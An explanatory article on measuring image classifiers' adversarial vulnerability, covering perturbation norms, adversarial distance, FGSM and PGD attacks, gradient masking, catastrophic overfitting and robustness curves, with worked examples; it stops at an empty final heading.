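# Measuring adversarial vulnerability across the full range of perturbation sizes

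## What does it mean to measure a classifier's adversarial vulnerability?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its adversarial vulnerability is how easily someone can make it return a wrong label by deliberately making a small change to the input. Researchers have studied the problem mostly on images, often using three collections: MNIST (small grey-scale pictures of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

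A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey-scale image as a vector x with one brightness value per pixel, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A colour image has three such values per pixel. The network turns x into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then rescales the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities. The predicted class has the highest probability and also the highest logit.

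Training needs a number for how bad an output is. This is the loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class: about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training changes the network's weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input to push the loss up. The useful quantity is then the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a vector with one entry per pixel value, each entry being the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. For a small change δ,

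loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + gradient · δ,

where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up". The gradient-sign attack relies on this approximation and takes a single step.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the name "adversarial examples" to inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. They searched for the image nearest to the original, in Euclidean distance, that the network would put in a different, chosen class. The changes can be too small for a person to see. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network fail by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. An attacker may want a particular wrong class or accept any, and the measures below count any wrong class as a success.

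### How large is a change?

A norm measures how slight a change to an image is. Four norms are in use, and the table applies each to two changes. The first is a change of (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) to a four-pixel image. The second is a change of 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps, to each of the 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

| Norm | What it measures | (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) | 8/255 on all 3,072 values |
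|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of altered coordinates | 2 | 3,072 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.07 | 96.4 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 0.05 | 1.74 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.04 | 0.031 |

The four-pixel change is the smaller of the two in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, and the larger in ℓ∞. (Strictly, ℓ0 is a norm in name only, since doubling a change leaves its ℓ0 size the same. For colour images Carlini and Wagner count altered pixels rather than altered values, so their figure for the last column would be 1,024.)

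The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8/255. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times as much, but not all 3,072 values by 8/255. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so a classifier that resists attacks under one may well fail under the other.

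The meaning of a perturbation budget also depends on the scale of the data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The 0.1 is in rescaled units, so it isn't a tenth of the range from black to white and can't be compared with 8/255 without conversion.

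### Adversarial distance and robust accuracy

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Starting from a correctly classified input x, an attacker has to reach it, and the shortest way there gives the adversarial distance:

r(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the classifier is wrong on x + δ.

The bars stand for the size of δ in the chosen norm. If the classifier is already wrong on x, no change is needed, so r(x) = 0. Robust accuracy, ρ(ε), is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every change of size ε or less.

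These two quantities describe the same geometry. An input withstands every change up to ε exactly when r(x) is greater than ε, and so

ρ(ε) = the share of inputs with r(x) > ε.

The strict inequality is a convention. When r(x) equals ε, the attacker can just reach the boundary, where two classes tie, so we have to decide whether a tie counts as an error. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) assumes that a perturbation ending on the boundary flips the label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) likewise calls a point ε-robust only if its distance to the boundary exceeds ε.

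Suppose five test images have ℓ∞ distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20. Ordinary accuracy, ρ(0), is 80% because the classifier gets one image wrong without any perturbation. Robust accuracy is 40% at a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, and 20% at 0.1. The average distance is 0.056, most of which comes from the last image. A robustness curve, which plots ρ(ε) against ε, would show all five distances.

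There is no simple way to determine these distances for a real network. An attack that finds a misclassified image at distance 0.03 proves that r(x) is at most 0.03. If an attack fails, r(x) could still be within the range it searched, because a better attack might succeed. Any error in robust accuracy measured by attacks is therefore an overestimate.

### Wrong compared with what?

Papers disagree about what counts as success for the attacker. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by what each paper compares the new prediction with:

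- the old prediction ("prediction change");
- the true label of the original input ("corrupted instance");
- the true label of the altered input ("error region").

All three definitions agree if the classifier was right on the original input and small changes never alter the true label. Otherwise they can differ. For example, suppose inputs are two bits, the true rule is "both bits are 1", and a classifier has learned exactly that rule. Flipping one bit of (1, 1) changes the prediction, so the prediction-change distance is 1. The error-region distance is infinite, because this classifier is never wrong. Diochnos and his co-authors recommend the error-region definition for general use. The field has not settled on it, and *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) still lists all three.

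From here on, r(x) is based on errors against the true label of the original input. For images and small budgets, this is nearly always equivalent to the error-region definition, since a photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog after a change of 8/255. With a large enough budget, an attacker could redraw a 3 as an 8, and the two definitions would then give different results.

The more common disagreement is with the prediction-change definition, and it concerns only inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. These have r(x) = 0 here, but a positive distance under the prediction-change definition. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, note that the prediction-change distance has the advantage that it can be estimated on data without labels. The drawback is clearest for a classifier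 that gives every input the same label. Such a classifier is useless, but its prediction-change distance is infinite because no perturbation changes its prediction.

Milder versions occur in practice. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) estimated prediction-change distances for two CIFAR-10 networks, dividing each distance by the length of the image vector. The average was 3.0% for the network with a 22.6% test error and 2.3% for the network with an 11.5% test error, so the less accurate network appeared more robust. One can't tell from these averages how much of the difference comes from images that the less accurate network already misclassified.

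### The linear case, worked in full

The distance has an exact formula for a linear classifier with two classes. Such a classifier computes the score w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant, and picks the class by the sign of the score. Its decision boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero.

A change δ moves the score by w·δ. To reach the boundary the attacker has to cancel the whole score, and the question is how large a δ that takes. The most that a change of size ε can move the score is ε times the dual norm of w, a second norm that belongs to the one chosen for δ. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The attacker thus succeeds once ε times the dual norm of w reaches |w·x + b|, which gives

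distance to the boundary = |w·x + b| / (dual norm of w).

*Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) used a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm, well before anyone wrote about adversarial examples.

Take w = (1, −2, 0.5) and an input with a score of 0.7 whose correct class is the positive one.

- **ℓ∞:** the dual norm is 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5, and the distance is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. The change that achieves it is (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2), which moves each coordinate by the full amount against the sign of its weight. The score falls by 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7.
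- **ℓ2:** the dual norm is √(1 + 4 + 0.25) ≈ 2.29, and the distance is about 0.31. The change is about (−0.13, 0.27, −0.07), straight along w.
- **ℓ1:** the dual norm is the largest weight, 2, and the distance is 0.35. The attacker spends everything on the second coordinate: (0, 0.35, 0).

The ℓ0 distance is 1, since altering the second coordinate is enough.

The formula allows any altered input, but pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. If the input is (0.1, 0.5, 0.5), the first coordinate can fall by only 0.1. The other two must supply the remaining 0.6, at a rate of 2.5 per unit of ε, so the true ℓ∞ distance is 0.24 rather than 0.2.

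The number of coordinates matters more than a three-coordinate example can show. If a linear classifier has 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01, and the score is still 0.7, the ℓ1 norm of w is 30.7. The ℓ∞ distance is then 0.023, inside a budget of 8/255, while the ℓ2 distance is about 1.26, far outside a budget of 0.5. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy based their explanation of adversarial examples on this effect, in which many changes, each too small to notice, add up to a large change in the score. They also tested it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, whose error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. The worst change to a linear model's input can be calculated exactly, so these error rates give the true robust accuracy rather than an estimate, with ρ(0) = 98.4% and ρ(0.25) = 1%.

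With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and score. The distance to the boundary with a rival class is the gap between the predicted class's score and the rival's, divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors. The smallest of these distances across all rivals is the distance to the decision boundary. Etmann and colleagues show that the same formula holds for networks made of linear pieces, as most image classifiers are, if the piece around x extends as far as the boundary, but they note that in practice it usually doesn't.

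Linear classifiers can also mislead because changing the norm never changes the order of inputs from most to least vulnerable. It only changes the constant by which every input's score is divided. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) shows that the order can change when the boundary is curved, using the parabola x₂ = x₁² as an example. The points (0, −1) and (1.89, 0.55) are both at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from that curve, but in ℓ∞ the first is still at distance 1 while the second is at about 0.75. The choice of norm can therefore affect which inputs look vulnerable.

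### Two old traditions

Researchers have summarised these distances in two ways almost from the start. One is to average them. Szegedy and his co-authors reported the average smallest distortion for each of their models, and Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard formally defined robustness as the expected ℓ2 norm of the smallest perturbation that flips the predicted label.

A toy problem from the literature shows why a classifier's accuracy doesn't measure its adversarial vulnerability. Each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, with a small amount a added to every pixel if the line is vertical and subtracted from every pixel if it is horizontal. A linear classifier that uses only overall brightness gets every image right without learning anything about lines. But with d pixels, the images' average distance to its boundary is √d × a, and shrinking a makes this distance as small as one likes.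 For 25 pixels and a = 0.02, it is 0.1.

The other tradition fixes a budget and counts errors. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy reported that a maxout network, a type of neural network then in common use, misclassified 89.4% of MNIST images altered within their budget of 0.25. This kind of figure became the usual benchmark. Bunzel (2026) writes in *VanillaBench* that the standard way to present a defended model is now to give its accuracy on untouched images and its accuracy under a standardised attack. He took 186 such models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses four settings, each with a single budget: ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 0.5 on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-100 (a version with a hundred classes) and ℓ∞ 4/255 on ImageNet.

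The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the 8/255 setting has an accuracy of 93.6% on untouched images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. This means r(x) is zero for 6.4% of the test images, and positive but no more than 8/255 for at least another 18.3%. For the remaining three quarters, we know only that AutoAttack found no error within 8/255. The score would be the same if the nearest error were at 9/255 or at 90/255.

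## What does a gradient-sign attack at one budget show, and what does it miss?

The gradient-sign attack needs only one gradient per image, so it takes very little compute. Goodfellow and colleagues, who named it the "fast gradient sign method" (FGSM), wanted a quick way to generate adversarial examples and train networks on them. Other researchers soon used it to score defences as well, where its shortcuts matter more.

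### Deriving the step

Write g for the gradient of the loss at the original input x. To first order, a change δ raises the loss by g·δ, and the attacker wants the largest rise that an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows. The sum g·δ has one term gᵢδᵢ per coordinate. The ℓ∞ limit applies to each coordinate on its own, so the attacker can maximise each term separately, by giving δᵢ the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The best step is therefore

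δ = ε · sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. If g = (2, −0.5, 0.1) and ε = 0.03, the attack changes the three coordinates by (0.03, −0.03, 0.03), for a predicted rise of 0.078. The third coordinate moves as far as the first although it matters twenty times less, because under ℓ∞ moving it costs nothing extra.

For a linear classifier with two classes, this attack finds the worst perturbation within the budget. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the score be w·x + b. The usual loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), and its gradient is −y·w times a positive number. That number varies with x, so the loss is curved, but the signs of the gradient don't change with x. The attack therefore lowers y(w·x + b) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which the linear distance formula shows is the largest reduction possible within the budget.

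A gradient-sign attack can fail even on a linear model if there are three classes. Suppose the input is a single brightness value v, measured from mid-grey, and the scores are −v for "dark", 0.2 for "medium" and v for "bright". At v = 0 the model picks "medium", and a change of just over 0.2 in either direction makes it wrong. But the contributions of "dark" and "bright" to the gradient cancel, so the gradient is zero and the attack leaves the input unchanged at any budget.

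Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that the attack is guaranteed to find the worst change if the gradient is constant throughout the permitted range. Deep networks don't meet that condition. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its FGSM example and found that it crosses many of the network's linear pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind Goodfellow's linear explanation of adversarial examples. The finding matters less for the attack itself, because neighbouring pieces can have similar gradients and the attack uses only their signs.

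### Three ways in which the evidence is local

An accuracy figure from this attack relies on one gradient per image, taken at the unaltered input. It applies only to the budget tested and the images in the sample.

Any accuracy measured on a test set describes only a sample of images. With 1,000 images, a measured accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and with 10,000 images about 0.5. The source of the images can matter far more, especially after adversarial training, in which each training step uses images altered by an attack on the current network. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2020) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained against multi-step attacks reached nearly 100% accuracy under a seven-step attack on their training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured about 50% on test images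 for a network trained in a similar way. The runs and the attacks differ, but most of the gap probably comes from using training images in one case and test images in the other.

More images reduce the sampling error. They do nothing about the single gradient or the single budget.

### A step that goes too far

Take a two-class network and follow one image along its gradient-sign direction. Let t be the ℓ∞ size of the change, so that an attack with budget ε lands at t = ε. Let the margin, meaning the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class, be

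margin(t) = (t − 0.3)(t − 0.5).

The network is wrong between t = 0.3 and t = 0.5, where the margin is negative. At t = 0 the margin is 0.15 and its slope is −0.8, so linearisation predicts that the margin reaches zero at t = 0.15/0.8 = 0.1875, but it first reaches zero at t = 0.3.

| Budget ε | Margin predicted by linearisation | Actual margin at t = ε | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.08 | fails |
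| 0.2 | −0.01 | 0.03 | fails |
| 0.4 | −0.17 | −0.01 | succeeds |
| 0.8 | −0.49 | 0.15 | fails |

At a budget of 0.8, the step passes over the whole error region and lands on the far side. The image is no safer than at 0.4, since an attacker who may change it by 0.8 may also change it by 0.4. For the same reason, true robust accuracy can never rise with the budget, although accuracy measured with a one-step attack can.

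A one-step attack on a real network can become less effective as its budget grows. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an undefended ImageNet network with a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class the network considers least likely. The network's accuracy was 30.8% at 2/255, 27.2% at both 4/255 and 8/255, and 29.5% at 16/255. Accuracy rose at the largest budget, although *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of attack code, tells users that a larger ε makes misclassification more likely. True robust accuracy at 16/255 can't exceed the 27.2% measured at smaller budgets, so the 29.5% figure is too high by at least 2.3 points.

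A successful FGSM attack at budget ε proves that the network is vulnerable at ε and at every larger budget, but a failed attack shows only that the network classifies one perturbed image correctly. The permitted changes to a CIFAR-10 image fill a cube in 3,072 dimensions, and FGSM tries only one of its 2³⁰⁷² corners.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how misleading an attack's failures can be. An earlier paper reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 after testing its defence only with FGSM. But an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and a classifier has to give identical images the same label. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy at that budget is therefore at most 10%.

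### What iteration repairs

An attacker can avoid relying on one gradient by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues use it, repeats the update

x_new = project(x_old + α · sign(gradient at x_old)),

where α is the step size. The projection takes any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value and puts it back at the limit. The attack starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can restart it from other random points and keep the worst result.

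In the example above, suppose PGD starts at t = 0 and stays on the same line, with step size α = 0.1 and budget ε = 0.8. It moves to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and then 0.4, where the margin is lowest and the slope is zero. It therefore stops on a misclassified input that FGSM missed at the same budget.

Mądry and colleagues tested the same networks with FGSM and PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against PGD, classified 87.3% of untouched images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, so FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten points. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts.

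Some evidence suggests that a better attack would not lower these figures much further. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. For small networks, researchers can check PGD against an exact calculation. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) did this for an MNIST network at a budget of 0.1 and found a true robust accuracy of 96.8%, compared with 97.53% under PGD. The small gap is reassuring about PGD, but only for a small network on an easy data set.

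### Gradient masking

A one-step attack is least informative on a network trained to resist it. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network partly on one-step adversarial examples. At a budget of 4/255, its accuracy under the one-step attack was 74.0%, compared with 27.2% for the undefended network. When they repeated the same kind of step many times, recomputing the gradient each time, the trained network's accuracy fell to 7.5%, barely above the undefended network's 5.5%. Under another iterated attack, which steps away from the true class, the trained network's accuracy was 25.2%, slightly below the undefended network's 28.1%.

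*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained how this can happen. Training against a one-step attack lowers the loss on whatever examples the attack produces, which it can do in two ways. The network can become correct throughout the permitted range, or its loss can become so sharply curved near the data that the gradient there points in a useless direction and the attack produces harmless examples. Researchers call the second effect gradient masking.

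Tramèr and colleagues tested for it on Kurakin's trained network by taking a random step before computing the gradient. Each step used half the budget, so the total change was no larger than before. At 16/256, the error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Perturbations computed on a different, undefended network caused 36.3% error, also more than a single gradient step on the trained network itself. The average gradient was longer in the trained network (0.17) than in an undefended one of the same design (0.10), so a flat loss can't be the explanation.

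Kurakin and colleagues also found a flaw in using FGSM as a test, which they called label leaking. Networks trained on FGSM examples sometimes classified them more accurately than the original images. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and they believe the resulting pattern is simple enough for a network to recognise and infer the label from. The effect vanished with attacks that don't use the label, and they advise against evaluating robustness with FGSM in its standard form. They also noticed that training at one fixed ε made networks robust only at that value, so they drew a new ε at random for each training example.

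### Catastrophic overfitting

Training against PGD requires a gradient for every step of the attack, so there is a strong incentive to make one-step training work. Wong and colleagues showed that it can by training CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM at 8/255 and testing them against 50-step PGD with 10 restarts. Accuracy under PGD was 0.00% when the training attack started from the unaltered image and 44.01% when it started from a random point within the budget. Both networks classified about 85% of unaltered images correctly. They named the failure "catastrophic overfitting", in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero during training while the network remains robust to FGSM.

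Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed one such collapse, which came around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had been a good substitute for PGD, and the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM.

Kim and colleagues found that the collapsed networks behave much like the overshoot example. They tested 100 points along the FGSM step for each image and counted the images that the network classified correctly at both ends but wrongly somewhere in between. In one training run, such images began to appear in epoch 22, when accuracy under PGD collapsed. They disappeared between epochs 45 and 72, when that accuracy recovered, and returned with the next collapse. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial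 Training* (2021) compared attacks that used 20%, 60% and 100% of the FGSM step. Longer steps did more damage before the collapse, but shorter ones did more afterward.

Kim and colleagues blamed the collapse on the fixed length of the perturbations used in training. An experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggests that this is not the complete explanation. They trained with PGD but moved every perturbation to a corner of the permitted cube, so that each pixel changed by the full 8/255. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, almost the same as the 50.48% from ordinary PGD training. Always training at full length therefore seems to do no harm when several gradients determine the direction. With the step size that Wong and colleagues recommend, the random start prevented collapse up to a budget of 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%.

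Researchers are still working on the problem. *SORA* (2026) describes the same sudden fall to 0% and groups the proposed remedies into families, such as adding randomness or adapting the step size. *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* calls the fundamental cause poorly understood and traces the collapse to rapid growth of the "mixed Hessian", the matrix of second derivatives taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weights. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern.

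*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in directions that hardly affect the training loss. Pan saved a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches during the collapse. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on untouched images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan's remedy is to keep a running average of the weights and return to it whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD drops too far on held-out images. None of Pan's runs collapsed when this safeguard was added to a modified one-step method.

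Pan also tested the collapsing network with a weaker PGD attack of three steps of 2/255 each and measured 86% robust accuracy. An iterated attack with too few steps can therefore mislead in the same way as FGSM.

### A budget is not a distance

Many fixed-budget attacks return an altered image, and it is tempting to read its distance from the original as the adversarial distance.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, show that an attack can return an image much farther away than the nearest decision boundary. They trained a small network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 wavelet coefficients (a compressed description of the image) as input instead of pixels. For each image, they searched for the closest "flip point", where the two classes have equal probability. For one ship image, they compared this point with the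 result of a common attack that minimises the loss for the label "plane" within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The attack returned an image at distance 0.494, while the closest flip point was at 0.178.

As designed, the attack searched for the input within 0.5 that the network would misclassify most confidently, and such inputs tend to lie near the edge of the permitted range. Its direction was only 12.7 degrees from that of the flip point. If the boundary were flat there, the attack's path would have crossed it at 0.178/cos(12.7°) ≈ 0.18, so nearly all the excess distance came from continuing past the boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary confirmed that the path crosses the boundary well before 0.494. This result covers one image and one small network. The 0.178 is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, since their search could have missed a closer point, but a closer point would not make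 0.494 a better estimate.

A gradient-sign attack at one budget returns no distance for images far from the decision boundary. For example, one image had its closest flip point at a distance of 2.14, which an attack with a budget of 0.5 cannot reach.

In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) found that the versions of PGD in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, continue after the predicted class changes until they have used the full budget. This doesn't affect the count of successes at ε, but it makes the returned distances much too large. Minimum-norm attacks avoid the problem by searching for the smallest successful change.

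### Sweeping ε along one direction

Varying the step length improves on FGSM and still needs only one gradient. The attack computes sign(g) once, tries many step lengths t, and records the smallest at which the network is wrong. In the overshoot example, a fine enough sweep finds the error just beyond t = 0.3. The result is an upper bound on r(x), because a different direction might reach an error at a smaller step length. Besides the single gradient, the sweep requires one evaluation of the network per step length tried.

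The sweep also removes the false recovery at large budgets. Once an image fails at some t, it counts as vulnerable at every budget of t or more, so the measured curve never rises as the budget grows. It still lies on or above the true robustness curve.

The values of t need to be closely spaced, because testing only 0.2 and 0.8 in the example would miss the error. Bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval with a correct prediction at one end and a wrong one at the other, is faster but needs an error to start from. If the line crosses the boundary several times, bisection may find a later crossing instead of the first.

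On their small network, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found a bound close to the true distance by searching along the gradient itself (they worked in ℓ2, where the best linear step follows the gradient rather than its signs). The distance to the boundary in that direction was on average 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point, but for 7% of the images, the search left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary. Using the gradient to calculate the distance, without searching along the line, was much less accurate. Except for images very close to the boundary, the calculated distance was often several times too small, in some cases by a factor of 20 or more.

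That network had no adversarial training. A sweep should also expose many of the collapsed networks that Kim and colleagues studied, because their errors lie on the FGSM line at shorter steps. Gradient masking is harder to overcome. Tramèr and colleagues took 500 images that Kurakin's trained network classified correctly and searched for successful perturbations closely aligned with its gradient. At budgets of 10/256 and above, they found none for about 80% of the images. Yet one random step followed by one gradient step had produced errors on 64.8% of test images at 16/256. Many of the errors that the search missed were within the budget, in directions that the gradient at the original image did not indicate.

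## What does the whole range of budgets reveal that one budget hides?

A robustness curve shows robust accuracy at every perturbation budget for one model, data set and norm. Testing at a single budget gives only one point on that curve, even if the attack never misses an error.

### The curve and the area under it

The curve carries the same information as the sorted list of adversarial distances. Let F(ε) be the share of inputs with r(x) ≤ ε, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution function of r(x). Every input has a distance either above ε or not, so

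ρ(ε) = 1 − F(ε).

The curve starts at ordinary accuracy, ρ(0), and never rises. With n test images, it drops by 1/n at each image's distance to its nearest error. A steep stretch means many images have their nearest error at about that budget, and a level stretch means none do.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves*, which proposed the name, plots F instead of ρ, so its curves rise from the ordinary error rate. It also defines a "margin curve" for the prediction-change distance.

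The area under ρ has a simple meaning. An image with distance r(x) counts as correct at every budget below r(x) and at none from there on, so it adds a strip of height 1/n and length r(x) to the area. Stacking the strips of all n images gives

∫ ρ(ε) dε = the mean of r(x),

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The habit of averaging distances and the habit of counting errors at a fixed budget thus use the same curve. Averaging takes its area, and a fixed budget takes its height at one point.

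One model can be more accurate than another at a given budget but have a smaller area under its curve of accuracy against budget. For example, an image's distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes a model misclassify it, and on four test images model A has distances 2, 2, 2 and 2, while model B has 1, 1, 6 and 6. At a budget of 1.5, model A classifies all four images correctly and model B only two. But the area under the curve equals the mean distance, which is 2 for model A and 3.5 for model B.

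| Budget ε | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 50% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% |

A is more robust at budgets between 1 and 2, and B is more robust between 2 and 6. The area under the curve, which equals the mean distance, is 2 × 1 = 2 for A and 1 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 for B. Comparing only the accuracies at 1.5 therefore favors A, while comparing only the means favors B and hides the fact that half of B's images fail at a budget of 1.

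### Five training methods, three budgets

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed early on that trained networks behave like A and B. They took small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had published, all with the same four-layer design, and attacked them with PGD under ℓ∞. The networks differed in how their developers had trained them:

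- standard training, with no defence;
- adversarial training;
- a "robust loss", which lowers a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss;
- adversarial training plus a term that pushes the decision boundary away from the training images ("margin + adversarial");
- a similar term that works on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances at once ("universal margin").

Converted from error rates to robust accuracy, their results are:

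| Budget | Standard | Adversarial | Robust loss | Margin + adversarial | Universal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. All three budgets are ordinary choices, since papers on CIFAR-10 typically use ℓ∞ budgets of up to 10/255. A researcher could therefore promote or criticise adversarial training by choosing which budget to report.

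The last change of rank may reflect a very small difference, because 8% and 9% are rounded figures. The reversal between adversarial training and the robust loss is much larger: adversarial training goes from leading by five points to trailing by eleven at 4/255. PGD gives only upper bounds on accuracy, so the true curves might cross at a different budget. But for adversarial training to still lead at 4/255, PGD would have to overstate the accuracy of the robust-loss network by at least eleven points more than that of the adversarially trained network.

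Risse and colleagues also found that the curves of two networks, one for MNIST and one for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format), change slope at about 0.1, the ℓ∞ budget used to train them. The researchers suggest that this could be a sign of overfitting to the budget. If training moves the boundary only just past 0.1, the network scores well at 0.1 but fails on many images at slightly larger budgets. They don't report such a bend for their CIFAR-10 or traffic-sign networks, so the effect isn't universal. Kurakin and colleagues similarly found that training at one fixed ε made networks robust only at that value.

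Few papers at the time tested enough budgets to show any of this. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at a single budget, five used at least two budgets but did not cover a wide range, and only five covered a wide range. Three of those last five studied randomized smoothing, a method that produces a radius for every image anyway.

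### How often can two curves cross?

The robustness curves of two classifiers can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite sets of budgets with no budget in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

The proof uses points on a line. Suppose we want the first classifier to be more robust at budgets 1 and 3, and the second at 2 and 4. Let the first classifier switch from class 0 to class 1 at −4, and the second at +4. All class-0 points lie to the left of −4 and all class-1 points to the right of +4, so both classifiers label every point correctly. With a budget of up to 4, an attacker can fool the first classifier only on class-0 points, because class-1 points are more than 8 away from its boundary. Likewise, the attacker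 can fool the second classifier only on class-1 points. We can therefore adjust the first classifier's curve by moving class-0 points and the second's by moving class-1 points, without either change affecting the other curve.

Seven points are enough:

- two class-0 points at distance 1.5 from the first boundary and two at distance 3.5;
- one class-1 point at distance 0.5 from the second boundary and two at distance 2.5.

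| Budget | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 7 correct | 6 of 7 |
| 2 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 3 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 4 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

More points produce more crossings. The theorem shows that, in general, comparing two classifiers at a few well-chosen budgets can't establish which is more robust at the rest. We can't infer from it how often real curves cross, because its data are constructed to make the curves cross.

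### Thirty defences

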